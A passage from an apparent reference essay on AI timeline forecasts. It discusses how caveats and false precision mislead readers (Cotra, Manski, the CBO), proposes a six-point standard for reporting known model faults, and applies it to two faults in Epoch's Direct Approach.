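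Caveats may make a weak number look stronger, because a long list of them suggests careful work. Alexander noted that Open Philanthropy called the forecast "informal", although it ran to 169 pages and was likely to influence millions of dollars in funding. A reader could easily take its length and candour as evidence that the date was reliable.

Saying less would not have helped anyone, since critics found the weak input in Cotra's model partly because she had pointed to it. But a warning should be in the same units as the forecast. Readers can adjust a forecast date if they are told that a threefold annual gain from algorithms would bring it forward by more than a decade, but not if they are told only that little research went into the input. It is also hard to quote the date honestly without including the more specific warning.

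The economist Charles Manski has made the opposite complaint, that analysts who advise governments disclose too little. In 2011 he criticised "incredible certitude", his term for exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. One of his examples was the Congressional Budget Office's forecast that the American health reforms of 2010 would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The office gave no range, even though the result depended on how people, employers and insurers would respond to the law. Legislators then argued over the figure as if it were a measurement.

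Officials often want a single number. Manski retells a story, possibly apocryphal, in which an economist offers President Lyndon Johnson a range and Johnson replies that ranges are for cattle. Manski answers that a single number hides disagreements that policymakers have to deal with anyway. He recommends that analysts start with assumptions that almost everyone accepts, show the wide range of results these allow, and then show how each stronger assumption narrows it.

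His argument also applies to corrections. A discrepancy term of 0.02 nats or a probability of 66 percent can be as falsely precise as the forecast it qualifies. This is a reason for forecasters who can't justify a single adjustment to report results under named assumptions, such as one date for each plausible growth rate. It is also a reason to give a range, as METR did when it put an error it couldn't estimate precisely at 0 to 60 percent.

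### A short reporting standard

The following standard is this reference's synthesis of these practices, and none of the organisations above has adopted it. Under it, a forecaster would report six things about each known fault.

1. **The fault.** Say whether the formula has the wrong form, its constants are poor estimates, or an input is a guess.
2. **Its size in the fitted range.** Give the error where data exist, so that other people can check it.
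3. **Its direction.** Say which way the fault pushes the forecast, or that nobody knows.
4. **Its effect on the forecast.** Give the new date or probability after correcting the fault, or the range under reasonable alternatives.
5. **The uses it rules out.** Name the conclusions that readers are likely to draw and shouldn't.
6. **The result that would retire the model.** Describe an observation that would make the forecaster stop using it.

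METR's March note covers the first three items on this list very well, and its January statement covers the fifth. Neither document describes how the errors affect the forecast, apart from the remark about the AI Futures Project's model, and neither specifies what result would make METR abandon the time horizon as a measure.

The table applies the standard to two of the faults in Epoch's Direct Approach, using the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the tests by Convergence Analysis, and Liu's estimate of how well people detect AI.

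| | Constants in the scaling law | Guess about human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Hoffmann's group estimated them badly | The slowdown factor comes from a poll of Epoch's staff |
| Size in the fitted range | Chinchilla's total loss is too low by less than 3% | No fitted range exists; the poll's median was 53, while Liu's rough estimate is 5 to 14 |
| Direction | Compute threshold too high, date too late | If Liu is right, threshold too low and date too early |
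| Effect on the forecast | The refit lowers the threshold about a hundredfold and moves the notebook's median from 2054 to 2044 | A factor of 10 raises the threshold more than 10,000-fold; a range of 2 to 5 moves the interactive model's median from 2033 to 2076 |
| Uses it rules out | Quoting a median based on the old constants as a current estimate | Treating the threshold as a safe upper bound, or naming a most likely year |
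| Result that would retire it | A model whose loss on the same text and tokens falls below the refitted floor of 1.82 nats would retire the new constants | Judges who don't need about twice as much text when the reducible loss halves would retire the method |

The two faults may bias the forecast in opposite directions. Correcting the scaling law makes the date earlier, which on its own seems to leave Epoch's upper bound intact. But if people detect AI text about as well as Liu's estimate implies, the threshold is tens of times higher than the original, even with the corrected constants. Someone who reports only the first fault therefore shouldn't claim to know which way the forecast errs.

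The last row is the hardest to fill in and the most useful. Better constants can repair a bad fit, but the method also assumes that the amount of text a judge needs to tell a model's writing from a human's is inversely proportional to the model's reducible loss. Researchers could test this assumption without waiting for transformative AI, by asking people to tell human writing from the output of several models with known losses and checking whether the amount of text they need rises as the formula predicts.

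A forecaster has to state the effect of a model's known errors briefly enough to fit next to the forecast, so that people quote both. For the notebook version, they could write in a chart's caption: "The median is 2054 with the original scaling law and 2044 with the corrected one. A different guess about human judges could move the median by decades in either direction, so it should not be used as a date."

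A standard like this covers only the errors a forecaster knows about, and the AI 2027 forecasters did not know about the bug in their code. Forecasters still need to supply the information on Li's checklist so that other people can add to the list of known errors.
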